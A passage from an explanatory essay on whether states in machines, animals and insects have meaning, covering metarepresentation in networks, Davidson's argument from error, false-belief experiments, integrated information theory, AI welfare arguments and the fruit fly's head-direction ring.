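With faint stimuli, GY's high bets were no more likely to be on right answers than his low ones. The networks bet high less often when their inputs were noisy, but their bets were almost as informative as with clear inputs. So the model shows that one network can detect another's errors, but it doesn't reproduce GY's loss of self-knowledge.

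A second simulation is more encouraging, because the second network's ability to detect errors carried over to material it had not been trained on. Pasquali and colleagues trained this network on random patterns, froze its connections, and then had it bet on the first network's answers in a new task, recognizing strings of letters that followed certain rules. After the first network had trained briefly on these strings, its answers were right 81 percent of the time when the bet was high and 65 percent when it was low.

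Pasquali and colleagues deny that any of these networks is conscious. The second network also probably does not represent the first one's states as representations, because it responds to a mismatch but has no way to represent what those states are about. Cleeremans himself points out that redescription alone is too easy a requirement to meet, since every layer of an ordinary network redescribes the layer before it. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* (2025) proposes that a metarepresentation should instead represent the whole process that turns inputs into representations. A system could then compare, say, how it recognizes digits by sight with how it recognizes them by sound.

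### Davidson's argument from error

Donald Davidson, whose accidental double was Swampman, set a much higher standard. In a 1975 paper, "Thought and Talk", he argued that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief:

1. To believe something, you must understand that you could be mistaken.
2. To understand that, you must grasp the difference between what you believe and what is true.
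3. To grasp that difference, you must have the concept of belief.

He thought that we get this concept only by interpreting what other people say, so animals without language have no beliefs.

In a later paper, Davidson added the example of being surprised to find your pocket empty when you believed there was a coin in it. He thought that real surprise involves noticing the contrast between what you believed before and what you believe now, which means having a belief about a belief.

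The second and third steps are plausible, but the first goes well beyond the usual view that a belief must be able to be wrong. The frog's snap signal can be wrong even though the frog doesn't understand error. Bickhard's self-maintaining systems can even detect that an action has failed and try another. Davidson could reply that they respond to the failure without realizing that they were mistaken. That is a real difference between them and us, but he needs a reason to think that belief requires this realization.

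Davidson requires a believer to have the concept of belief, but not a separate belief about each belief, which would lead to an endless series. Someone who has the concept can apply it to any belief, including beliefs about beliefs. But a child's first beliefs are awkward to explain. On his view, she can't have beliefs before she has the concept of belief, and it is hard to see how she could have the concept before she has any beliefs, so she would have to acquire both together.

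Dennett also makes a more easily accepted connection between thinking about thoughts and language. A toddler hears "Hot!" near the stove and starts saying it to herself before she knows what it means. Dennett suggests that such half-understood words become labels, which we can then think about. He allows that a polar bear, which deals with snow expertly, has a sort of concept of snow, but without words the bear can't consider that concept or ask what snow essentially is. On this view, language lets us examine what we know, but we can know things without it.

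### Telling the record from the debt

The computer scientist Donald Perlis argued that a symbol means something to a system only if the system can tell the symbol from what it stands for. This requirement seems easier for a machine to meet.

Suppose a warehouse robot has stored "door 2 is open", and its camera now shows the door closed. A simple program would just replace "open" with "closed". But somebody may have closed the door since the robot stored the record, or the record may have been wrong from the start. If the record was wrong, the robot should also check its other records from the same sensor. It can do this only if it keeps track of its records separately from the doors.

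Some databases do part of this by storing two dates for every entry, one for when the fact held and one for when somebody entered it. Suppose a firm's database shows on June 1 that the firm owes $48,000, and on July 1 a clerk enters $40,000. If the new figure applies from July 1, the firm has paid off a loan, but if it applies from June 1, the old figure was a mistake. In the second case, the database can show both that the firm owed $40,000 on June 15 and that its records listed $48,000 that day.

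But the clerk decides whether the change is a repayment or a correction, and the database does nothing further with the difference. A robot that worked this out for itself, and then stopped relying on a faulty sensor, would come much closer to meeting Perlis's requirement. Even this robot would be comparing two of its own states, treating one as a record and the other as evidence of how things are, rather than comparing a symbol with the door itself. People have to do the same, so this is no reason to dismiss the robot. But Perlis's requirement therefore can't replace a theory of content, since something else has to explain why either state is about a door.

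### Maxi's chocolate

If Davidson is right, young children who don't yet have the concept of belief have no beliefs. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it. To answer correctly, a child has to see that Maxi has a false belief. None of the three-year-olds got both versions of the story right, compared with 57 percent of children aged four to six and 86 percent of those aged six to nine. In 2001 Henry Wellman and colleagues combined the results of 178 studies of this kind. Children of two and a half were wrong more than 80 percent of the time, and accuracy didn't reach 50 percent until about three years and eight months.

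Young children make a similar mistake about themselves. In another well-known experiment, a child sees a candy box, says it contains candy, and then finds pencils inside. When the experimenter asks what she thought was in the box before she opened it, a three-year-old often says "pencils".

Yet a three-year-old who looks for her shoes under the bed surely believes they are there. She may say so and argue with anyone who disagrees. Most people would sooner give up Davidson's first step than deny that she believes it.

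Davidson's supporters can question whether failing these tests shows that a child lacks the concept of belief. To pass, the child has to follow a story, understand the question, and resist pointing to where the chocolate really is. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon gave 15-month-old infants a test without words. The infants watched a woman put a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box when she couldn't see it. They looked longer if she reached for the box where the toy really was, as if they had expected her to act on her false belief. Critics replied that the infants might only have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. Other laboratories have since failed to repeat several of the infant results, and psychologists still disagree about what infants understand.

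Neither outcome would help Davidson much. If infants understand false beliefs, they have the concept of belief before they can talk, so the concept doesn't depend on language. If neither infants nor three-year-olds understand false beliefs, then three-year-olds have beliefs without having the concept.

### Seeing a dot without noticing

Dretske argued that you can be aware of a thing without being aware that you are aware of it. Suppose you look carefully at two pictures of scattered dots. One has a dot that the other lacks, but you don't notice any difference. If you see all the dots, you see the extra one, so your experiences of the two pictures differ, even though you aren't aware that they do. Dretske concluded that the experience itself, not a further awareness of it, makes you aware of the dot.

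One could object that your eyes registered the extra dot without your being aware of it. The more ordinary case of an accountant absorbed in a column of figures avoids this problem. She is aware of the figures but isn't thinking about her awareness. She could think about it if somebody interrupted her, and Davidson requires only that ability. Dretske's argument therefore works against the view that a system must constantly represent its own states, but it doesn't show that a system could do without the ability to represent them.

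### Knowing when to skip the test

A system might also monitor how reliable its states are without having a concept of belief. *Mirror-induced origination process of human self-consciousness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid food in one of four tubes. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans who hadn't seen where it went tended to look before choosing. They may have known that they didn't know where the food was, or they may have searched because they had no memory of its location, without registering that they lacked one.

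Comstock (2019) describes other experiments, in which animals learn to tell dense screens from sparse ones and can skip a trial rather than risk a wrong answer. As Comstock points out, telling the screens apart need not involve metacognition. Skipping the difficult ones need not either, because an animal could learn that screens of medium density tend to bring bad outcomes, just as it learns to avoid a bitter plant.

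In a good design, the animal therefore chooses whether to take the test before seeing it. In 2001 Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, usually let them choose between taking a memory test for a better reward and skipping it for a smaller, certain one. On the remaining trials they had to take the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on those they had to take, and they skipped more often when Hampton hadn't shown them a picture.

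A hypothetical example shows why the compulsory tests matter. Suppose that, after the same picture and the same delay, a monkey remembers well half the time and scores 90 percent, and remembers poorly the other half and scores 50 percent. It will average 70 percent on compulsory tests. If it skips whenever its memory is poor, it will score 90 percent on the tests it chooses to take. But if it skips because of the picture, the delay, or a whim, it will still score 70 percent on the tests it takes.

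*Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* (2022) reports a simulated neural network that evolved to behave much like Hampton's monkeys. Its behavior depended on units that adjusted the connections between other units, and wasn't a reflex triggered by particular inputs. Presumably the network has no concept of belief, so an animal could pass the test without one.

It is still unclear what a monkey represents when it skips a memory test. The content might be "my memory is weak", which is about one of its states, or "this test will probably go badly", which is about the world. In Hampton's experiment, both are usually true together. It would help to know whether a monkey that has learned to skip memory tests also skips difficult trials in a completely new task, before it has had time to learn which ones go badly. If it does, that would point to a general signal of uncertainty,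 as in the network that learned to bet on random patterns. In related tests, researchers have given honeybees the chance to opt out and asked language models to report on their internal states.

Even with a general signal of uncertainty, the monkey could judge only how far to rely on a memory. To meet Davidson's standard, it would also have to understand that the memory could be false. Simple machines can do something like judging how far to rely on a memory. Under one old internet protocol, a router stops using a route if it hasn't received an announcement of it for three minutes. If we forced the router to keep using old routes, more of its packets would probably get lost, much as the monkeys did worse on tests they couldn't skip. But the router checks only how long ago the route was last announced, and an engineer chose the three-minute limit.

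## Does meaning depend on consciousness?

A router feels no doubt when it stops using an old route, and some philosophers think this alone shows that its routing table means nothing to it. They accept the phenomenal intentionality theory, named for phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to be in a state. The theory holds that some experiences are about things simply because of what it is like to have them, and that everything else that is about something owes this at least partly to those experiences. Most theories of content don't start with consciousness. Millikan and Shea, for example, start with states that guide behavior and leave consciousness for later. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) note in *Consciousness and Intentionality* that philosophers have widely assumed that aboutness and consciousness are independent.

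### A picture that looks crooked

Horgan and Tienson (2002) imagine a "phenomenal duplicate" of you, a creature whose whole life has felt exactly like yours but which might otherwise be very different, even a brain in a vat. When a picture on a wall looks crooked to you, the duplicate has the same experience, which is accurate only if there is a crooked picture in front of the duplicate. The duplicate may even seem to fetch a level and find that the picture is straight and the wall uneven. So its experience can be right or wrong, although it may never have had any causal contact with pictures. Horgan and Tienson conclude that what the experience is like is enough to give it this content, though they allow that your surroundings determine which particular picture you are seeing.

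They make the same claim about thoughts. Thinking that rabbits have tails, they say, is a different experience from wondering whether rabbits have tails. It is also a different experience from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets, although the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no behavior could show which of these a speaker means. They argue that such differences go beyond the words that run through your head. For example, "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about the visitors or about going to see them, and hearing it one way is unlike hearing it the other way, even though the words are the same.

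This shows that understanding a sentence affects what it is like to hear it, but not that the experience gives the sentence its meaning. The difference in experience could result from a difference in content that has some other source. A blog post, *Horgan and Tienson on Phenomenology and Intentionality*, raises a similar problem for the crooked picture. It accepts that the experience represents a crooked picture, but holds that this must be because the experience plays whatever role a state has to play to represent one. Horgan and Tienson would then have to describe that role and show that experiences play it. The duplicate doesn't help them, because its experience leads to the same further experiences and apparent actions as yours, so its content could come from that role.

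The theory has an easy answer about Swampman, the accidental copy of Davidson. If his experiences depend only on the present state of his brain, they have content as soon as he appears. The theory is less helpful about the frog, because the snap signal would mean whatever a fly is like for the frog, if it is like anything, and nobody knows how to find out. The philosopher Woodward thinks the real problem with causal theories is that causal relations alone can't make one thing be about another. But it is no clearer how an experience can do this, unless we accept as a basic fact that experiences are about things.

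### What the accountant believes in her sleep

An accountant who is asleep still believes that her firm owes $48,000, though she isn't experiencing that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes several ways of dealing with such cases. On the strong version of phenomenal intentionality theory, only experiences are about anything, so she has no such belief while she sleeps. Few philosophers accept this, though Angela Mendelovici does. On the more popular moderate version, the belief gets its content indirectly from experiences. Horgan and Tienson think it does so through its connections with her conscious states.

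Uriah Kriegel's suggestion is closer to Dennett's. On his view, an unconscious state is about whatever an ideally rational interpreter would take it to be about. The interpreter need only be possible, and its own thoughts are conscious, so they don't need a further interpreter, which avoids the regress that threatened Dennett's view. But the same interpreter could presumably make sense of a thermostat or a chess computer, so Kriegel needs some reason to exclude them. And if a state's content depends on how somebody else would interpret it, the state doesn't obviously mean something to the system itself.

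According to Searle's version, known as the connection principle, an unconscious state is about something only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. His argument starts from the fact that we always think of things in a particular way. For example, someone who has never heard of H2O can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same stuff. Searle holds that this difference is plain in her conscious thoughts, but that no description of her neurons or behavior could fully capture it. While she is asleep, though, there are only neurons. So if she still wants water and not H2O, he argues, this can only be because her neurons can produce a conscious desire for water.

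The weak step in Searle's argument is the one about neurons and behavior. A thirsty woman who doesn't know that water is H2O won't reach for a bottle labeled "H2O" until someone tells her what the label means. Searle could say that such behavior is only evidence of what she wants. But if wanting water differs from wanting H2O in how her states combine to produce this behavior, her neurons can preserve that difference while she sleeps. Being able to cause a conscious thought isn't enough for content either, since a pill that makes people think of water isn't about water before anyone takes it.

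### Meanings that people don't notice

Piccinini calls the phenomenal theory a nonstarter as a general account because so much intentionality is unconscious. Experiments on perception and language provide good examples of unconscious intentionality.

In 1998 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press one key if a number was greater than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each number, another number appeared for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, which kept people from noticing it. People answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. Critics suggested that people had merely learned to connect certain shapes with certain keys, since the hidden numbers also appeared as visible ones. But in a later experiment the effect occurred with hidden numbers that never appeared as visible ones. The brain seems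 to have registered how large the hidden numbers were.

The psychologist David Swinney found something similar with ambiguous words in 1979. People listened to a story in which a man finds spiders, roaches and other bugs in his room. At the word "bugs", letters appeared on a screen, and the listeners had to decide whether the letters formed a word. They recognized both "ant" and "spy" faster than an unrelated word, although the story was plainly about insects. When the letters appeared a few syllables later, they recognized only "ant" faster. So when someone hears an ambiguous sentence in only one way, as in Horgan and Tienson's example, the other meaning may have been briefly active without being part of the experience.

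Neither experiment refutes the connection principle, since people can easily become conscious of the number 4 or of the other meaning of "bug". A better test is a state that never becomes conscious. English speakers know that "he" can refer to Jones in "Jones said that he would win" but not in "He said that Jones would win". Few can say why, and many linguists think speakers' brains represent a rule that introspection can't reveal. Searle denies that there is any such unconscious rule. He compares the brain to a plant that turns its leaves toward the sun. The leaves turn because of how the plant's cells grow, and saying that the plant is trying to get more light is just a convenient way to describe the result.

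Searle's principle also depends heavily on what "in principle" means. If it allows any change we might make to a brain, new nerve connections could perhaps make almost any state conscious, and the principle would exclude very little. If it allows only the brain as it is, the principle would exclude a belief cut off from consciousness by brain damage, but Searle wants to count that as a real belief.

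In the discussion of Piccinini's blog post, Mendelovici replied that she is happy for neuroscientists to talk of unconscious representations, and that a naturalistic theory best explains them. But she thinks conscious thoughts have a quite different feature, and that calling both "intentionality" doesn't show they are the same. On her view, unconscious beliefs and desires have something like derived content. Piccinini answered that conscious and unconscious states can both be about things that are false or don't exist, and that this is a large part of what needs explaining.

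Piccinini's argument is stronger for the hidden numbers, because their size makes a difference that their shape alone can't explain. But the participants in these experiments were all conscious people who already understood numbers and English. The results show that a state can have content without being conscious at the time, but not that a system that was never conscious could have states with content.

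### Meaning from the inside

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) makes the stronger claim that what an experience means to someone is the same as what it feels like. In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) imagine that Alice sees the house on fire, worries about her cat, and texts Bob. Shannon's theory can measure the text in bits, but in their view the meaning is in Alice's and Bob's experiences. Bob gets Alice's meaning only if the text produces an experience in him with a similar structure to hers.

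IIT begins with five features that Tononi thinks every experience must have: it exists for the person who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite limits, and has a structure. He then looks for a physical system with corresponding features. The method is to put the system's units into each possible state and see what happens next.

An AND gate turns on only if both of its inputs were on. If it is on, only one of the four possible pairs of inputs could have come before, so its state carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits about its causes. If it is off, three pairs are still possible, so its state carries only log₂ (4/3), or about 0.4 bits. IIT's own measures are more complicated, but they also depend on how far a state narrows down what came before and what comes next. In IIT, a "distinction" is a unit or group of units together with the cause and effect it picks out within the system. Distinctions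 whose causes and effects overlap are connected by a "relation". The distinctions and relations together make up the cause-effect structure, which, according to IIT, is the experience.

The system must also be integrated, which means that every way of cutting it into parts loses information. Suppose units A and B each copy the other's last state. If we cut the link from A to B and give B random input instead, we can no longer predict B's next state from A's, and we lose 1 bit. Cutting the other link also loses 1 bit. Now suppose that A copies a camera, B copies A, and C copies B. Nothing that B or C does can affect A, so blocking all influence from B and C on A loses nothing. A system's integrated information is the amount lost by the least damaging cut, so for this chain it is zero. The same is true of any purely feedforward network, in which signals never return to an earlier unit. According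 to IIT, such a network has no experience, so its states mean nothing to it.

### Two agents with the same score

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) used simulated evolution to compare the two kinds of network. Blocks fell one at a time through a 16-by-36 grid, drifting left or right, and an agent scored by catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Each agent could have up to two sensors, two motors and four units between them, and started with no connections. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced agents that never made a mistake.

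In six of these 13, the agents had feedback connections. Albantakis describes two agents with perfect scores, one with feedback between its two inner units and another whose connections all ran forward. By IIT's measure, the two inner units with feedback formed a single entity with its own boundary, whereas the feedforward agent was just a series of switches. Even the integrated pair had at most three distinctions, which Albantakis thinks could mean little more than "same" or "different". In a harder task that required more memory, evolution favored more integrated networks. She suggests that networks with feedback do more with fewer parts.

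We could describe both agents as trying to catch small blocks. Albantakis agrees that this description predicts what they do, but she thinks it captures how they look to us, not what anything means to them. Teleosemantics leads to a different answer because the same kind of selection shaped both agents. If an inner unit in either agent has the function of responding to small blocks, that unit can misrepresent them.

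We can't tell from the agents' behavior which theory is right, because they perform equally well in both cases. Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network with enough units could in principle perform any task. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into a general objection to IIT. They argued that if a network with feedback and one without would give the same reports about their experiences, no experiment that relies on reports can confirm that only one is conscious.

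### The same activity, two meanings

We usually assume that information comes in through the eyes and the brain works out what it means. In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) argue that a stimulus only triggers a state of the brain, and that the brain's own connections supply the meaning. This is why a dream can mean as much to us as a waking experience. To measure how far a stimulus is responsible for a state, they compare the state's probability given that stimulus (p) with its average probability over all possible stimuli (q):

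triggering coefficient = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

The coefficient is 1 if the stimulus makes the state certain, and 0 if the stimulus makes it no more likely. In one of the paper's examples, the coefficient is 0.83 because the stimulus raises the chance that a unit is on from about 44 percent to about 87 percent.

They illustrate the idea with two simulated networks, B1 and B2, each with 13 units that are either on or off. Eight units copy a strip of eight sensors. Above them, four detectors each watch five neighboring units, and a single unit at the top turns on when any detector does. The networks differ only in what their detectors respond to:

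| | Patterns that turn a detector on |
|---|---|
| B1 | 01110, 01100, 00110 |
| B2 | 01110, 00100 |

When the sensors show a row of three, the same units turn on in both networks. But their cause-effect structures differ, because B1's detector would also have responded to a row of two and B2's detector to a single dot. Mayner and colleagues conclude that the same activity means "segment" to B1 and "odd number, centered" to B2.

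Mayner and colleagues also tested how well each network suited two artificial environments. Both environments often produced rows of three, but one also produced many rows of two and the other many single dots. In each of 32 trials, a network received a sequence of four stimuli, and they compared how rich and varied the resulting structures were with those that random stimuli triggered. B1 did better in the environment with rows of two, and B2 in the one with single dots.

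That is unsurprising, since they designed the networks to detect those patterns. The calculations were too large to do in full, so they used a sample of the distinctions and relations, and they assumed that each network formed a single whole. The simulation shows how IIT assigns meanings, but doesn't test whether the networks have any.

It also shows how little these meanings depend on the world. B1's response to a row of three is the same whether something in its environment produces such rows or two shorter rows happen to overlap. Mayner and colleagues accept that in the second case there may be nothing for the experience to represent. They expect evolution and learning to make an animal's meanings fit its surroundings, though often not in a simple way. But then IIT by itself doesn't explain error. If a man mistakes a jacket for a stranger, IIT may describe what his experience is like,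 but it doesn't explain why the experience is mistaken.

### The conscious grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that IIT makes consciousness far too easy to build. His example was a square grid of simple logic gates, each connected to its neighbors. Cutting the grid in half means cutting about as many links as the grid is wide, so a wider grid has more integrated information. A large enough grid would have more integrated information than a human brain, and so under IIT would be more conscious, although it does nothing we would call intelligent.

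Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. He argued that our intuitions are a poor guide, and that someone staring at a blank wall is also conscious, at least of a stretch of empty space. Mayner and colleagues point out that much of the cortex at the back of the brain has gridlike connections, and they think these connections make space feel extended. IIT's supporters also cite the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons but seems to contribute little to consciousness. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi attribute this to its division into separate modules.

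A theory of consciousness may well have surprising consequences, so the grid of gates doesn't refute IIT. But the cerebellum shows at most that having many neurons isn't enough for consciousness, which doesn't establish that having the right connections is enough. The gridlike cortex belongs to people who can tell us what they experience, and we can't check a grid of gates that way.

### Interests without experience

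Few people would think we wrong a computer worm by deleting it, even if its list of vulnerable machines means something to it. A state with content can be right or wrong about something, but being wrong isn't necessarily bad for the system. To have interests, a system needs things to go well or badly for it. If staying in existence were enough to give a system interests, we would owe something to bacteria and lawns for their own sake.

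Many philosophers think that only conscious beings have interests. Lerchner argues that computation depends on a conscious "mapmaker" and concludes that digital systems cannot be moral patients, beings that matter morally for their own sake. In his view, giving a program a robot body wouldn't change this, just as connecting a weather model to live sensors doesn't turn it into weather. He thinks concern for AI welfare is a trap that distracts us from the risk of treating tools as people. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), he states that his findings don't reflect his employer's views.

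Even if Lerchner is right about computation, his conclusion goes too far. His argument would show that a program can't make a computer conscious. But a computer is also a physical object, and he allows that an artificial system with the right physical makeup could be conscious. He sees no reason to think that silicon chips have that makeup, but his argument about computation can't show that they lack it. IIT's supporters also doubt that ordinary computers are conscious, but their reason is how the circuits are connected. On their view, a differently built machine could be conscious even if it ran the same program.

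Lerchner also assumes that only conscious beings can be moral patients. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues question this in their 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They say AI systems might come to matter morally through consciousness or through "robust agency", which involves setting and pursuing goals using something like beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding kinds of agency also require a system to reflect on its goals or assess them rationally. Long and colleagues don't claim that agency is enough for moral status or that any existing system qualifies, but they argue that both are realistic possibilities and that companies should start to prepare.

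The case for the agency route is that frustrating someone's considered plans seems to wrong them even if they never find out. An objection is that we always imagine this person as conscious. If a system could never experience anything, it is hard to say why the success of its plans should matter to it.

A system's goals are also hard to identify. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize both usual methods. Inferring goals from behavior gives a result that depends on what we have already assumed about goals and agents, and looking for them inside the system requires knowing what its internal states mean. Mistakes could be serious, since Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that the dangers of mistreating AI systems and of losing control of them interact, which makes it hard to avoid both.

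The agency route is independent of the consciousness route only if a system can have desires without being conscious. Millikan's and Shea's approaches don't obviously rule this out. But if Searle is right, a system that could never be conscious has no desires, however well it plans.

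## What do insect brains have?

A bee that returns to a good patch of flowers behaves as if it wants nectar, whether or not it has any experiences. A bee has about a million neurons, and a fruit fly has fewer than 150,000. In brains this small, researchers can pick out one kind of cell, record its activity while the animal moves, and then change that activity to see how the animal responds. This can show whether a brain state that correlates with something in the world also affects the insect's behavior.

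### The fly's compass

A fruit fly's brain has a ring of nerve tissue near its center, and neurons called EPG cells each reach into one wedge of the ring. For *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman held flies' heads still and let them walk on a ball floating on air. A screen showed each fly a vertical stripe, which moved as it would have if the fly had really turned. A protein in the EPG cells glowed when the cells were active, and usually only one patch of the ring, called the bump, was bright. As a fly turned on the ball, the bump moved around the ring.

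The ring seems to do more than copy what the fly sees. A copy of a busier scene should have been wider or more complicated, but when nine flies saw a scene with several features, there was still one bump, about as wide as in the 15 flies that saw only the stripe. The bump also followed the flies' turns in complete darkness, though it gradually got out of step with them. When a fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds.

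Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used a laser to activate a different part of the ring, and a new bump formed there while the old one faded. When the laser stopped, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighboring positions. A "ring attractor" should behave this way because its active cells excite their neighbors and suppress the rest, so the activity settles into a single bump and sustains itself.

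The ring has no fixed position for north. When the stripe is straight ahead, the top of the ring may be active in one fly and the bottom in another. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* attributes this to changeable connections between the ring and the neurons that bring it visual information, and *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* notes that the match between ring positions and outside directions can change during an experiment. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* therefore uses "compass" to mean only that each neuron goes with the same outside direction for as long as that matters to what the insect is doing.

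This limits how the bump can be wrong. Seelig and Jayaraman's flies had not seen any scene on the ball before they walked in the dark, so it is hard to see what could have made the bump's starting position correct or mistaken. Its movements could still be mistaken, for example if a fly turned left and the bump didn't move. In the experiments with a screen, the fly's head is fixed in place, so the fly never changes direction. If the bump is about which way the fly is facing in the room, then, oddly, the experimenters are producing an illusion every time the bump moves.

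### Correcting a turn that never happened

A signal can track an animal's direction without the animal using it. Kim and colleagues moved the bump with a laser and found no significant effect on the flies' behavior. However, those flies were held in place while they beat their wings, and most of the evidence that flies use the ring comes from walking flies.

Flies sometimes walk for a long time at a steady angle to a landmark. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a second group of neurons, called FC2 cells, which have their own bump. When the researchers suddenly shifted the landmark by 90 degrees, the EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees too. In the trials they analyzed, the fly then turned back to its old course, and the FC2 bump stayed in place. So the FC2 bump seems to mark the direction the fly is trying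 to go. The researchers then used a laser to put the FC2 bump in one of two places, which should have given the flies goals about 180 degrees apart. The courses that 16 flies chose under the two conditions differed by 166 degrees on average.

Other cells compare the two signals. According to Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, three groups of cells each receive a shifted copy of the heading signal, and the copies are about 120 degrees apart. A simplified calculation shows why the shifts are useful. Let h be the fly's heading and g its goal, both measured clockwise, and suppose that two of the groups respond as follows:

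right-turn cells = 2 + 2 cos(g − h − 60°)

left-turn cells = 2 + 2 cos(g − h + 60°)

If the goal is 90 degrees to the right, the right-turn cells score about 3.7 and the left-turn cells about 0.3, so the fly turns right. If the fly is on course, both groups score 3 and it goes straight. Both groups also score the same when the fly is facing exactly the wrong way, but the third group, which is most active when the fly is far off course, makes it steer harder.

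When a fly turns, certain neurons normally push the bump around the ring. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) showed that stimulating such neurons shifts the heading signal in a predictable way. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) stimulated such neurons in flies that seemed to be holding a steady course. The bump jumped as if the fly had turned, and the fly typically then turned. In 40 percent of trials, this brought the bump back to where it had been. Flies tended to turn right when the bump had jumped one way and left when it had jumped the other, which in each case was the shortest way to bring it back.

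If a fly is on course and the experimenter shifts its bump by 60 degrees, the fly turns 60 degrees to compensate, which takes it off course. The natural explanation is that the ring misrepresented the fly's heading. This is probably the clearest case of error in an insect's brain, since the researchers caused the mistake and could watch the fly act on it. But they tested only four flies, and they had to infer each fly's goal from the direction it was already walking.

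We could describe the whole mechanism without mentioning content. The stimulation excites some cells, the activity on the ring moves, the steering cells on one side fire more than those on the other, and the legs turn the ball. But the description would be much the same for a fly that a gust of wind had really turned by 60 degrees, and that fly would end up back on course. To explain why the same response corrects one fly's course and takes the other off course, we have to mention how the bump relates to the direction the fly is facing. The ring therefore meets Shea's requirement that a system use a structural correspondence to perform a task. If keeping a course helped the fly's ancestors to survive, the ring also has the kind of history that teleosemantics requires.

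### A fly in a computer

In 2026 a startup called Eon Systems claimed to have put a working copy of a fly's brain into a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the model is based on electron microscope images of a fly's brain and has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and the body moves in a physics simulator. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* says that an earlier model without a body predicted motor behavior with 95 percent accuracy. ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix, let it control virtual body* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the emulated brain's own activity drives several distinct behaviors. All of these claims come from the company, not from an independent test.

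*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* used the fly's wiring as the structure of an artificial neural network that made a simulated fly start walking, walk straight and turn. But engineers can also make simulated bodies walk with networks that look nothing like a brain, so walking well is weak evidence that the states inside are like a fly's. Repeating Rayshubskiy and colleagues' experiment in the simulation would be more informative. If we shifted the simulated bump and the simulated fly made the right correction, its bump would at least have the same function as a real fly's.

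A map of the brain alone may also leave out too much. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's whole nervous system, published in June 2026, in which local circuits control much of the fly's behavior. The match between the ring and the outside world also depends on connections that change with experience, so a simulated ring whose connections are all fixed can't form a new match when the fly's surroundings change.

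If somebody overcomes these problems and the simulated bump works just like the real one, it would have to be about directions in the simulated world, since the simulated fly has no contact with any other. It is harder to say what would make the bump wrong. Unlike Davidson's accidental double, which had no history, the ring was copied from an animal in which it had a function, and perhaps a copy inherits its function as a gene does. But the engineers would have copied a useless part of the brain just as carefully, so the ring's usefulness doesn't explain why the simulated fly has one. The case for the simulated ring having a function would be stronger if the simulated flies could learn, or if the program copied only those that found food. Their rings would then have a history of success in their own world, although the programmers would still have decided what counted as starving there.

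### The wasp that went back forty times

For decades, cognitive scientists used the digger wasp Sphex as proof that insects are mindless. The wasp paralyzes a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, and leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside. Then she comes out and pulls it in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In Dean Wooldridge's 1963 account, one wasp did this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behavior that only seems intelligent, and Daniel Dennett referred to the story repeatedly over thirty years.

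Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and collected the later attempts to repeat the test:

| Who did the test | Which wasps | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Sphex, first colony | One wasp repeated her visit forty times |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, second colony | Wasps pulled the cricket straight in, some after two or three visits |
| The Peckhams, about 1900 | One American Sphex | She pulled the prey straight in after four, four and seven visits on different days |
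| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty visits before changing |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four visits |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American Sphex | 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 pulled the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it, and 4 didn't finish for other reasons |

Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source, a popular biology book from 1931, mentions it in the same paragraph as the forty visits. The visits may also serve a purpose. Some of Teschner's wasps had to go inside to turn around, and Jane Brockmann thought that repeating the procedure helped keep prey from getting stuck in the burrow.

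Some wasps do repeat the burrow check many times, so Keijzer's review doesn't show that the story is simply false. But even if the story were true of every wasp, it would have little bearing on whether a wasp's states have content. A frog's snap signal can be mistaken each time, even if the frog snaps at pellets all day. The repetition suggests only that the wasp doesn't use the fact that she has just checked the burrow.

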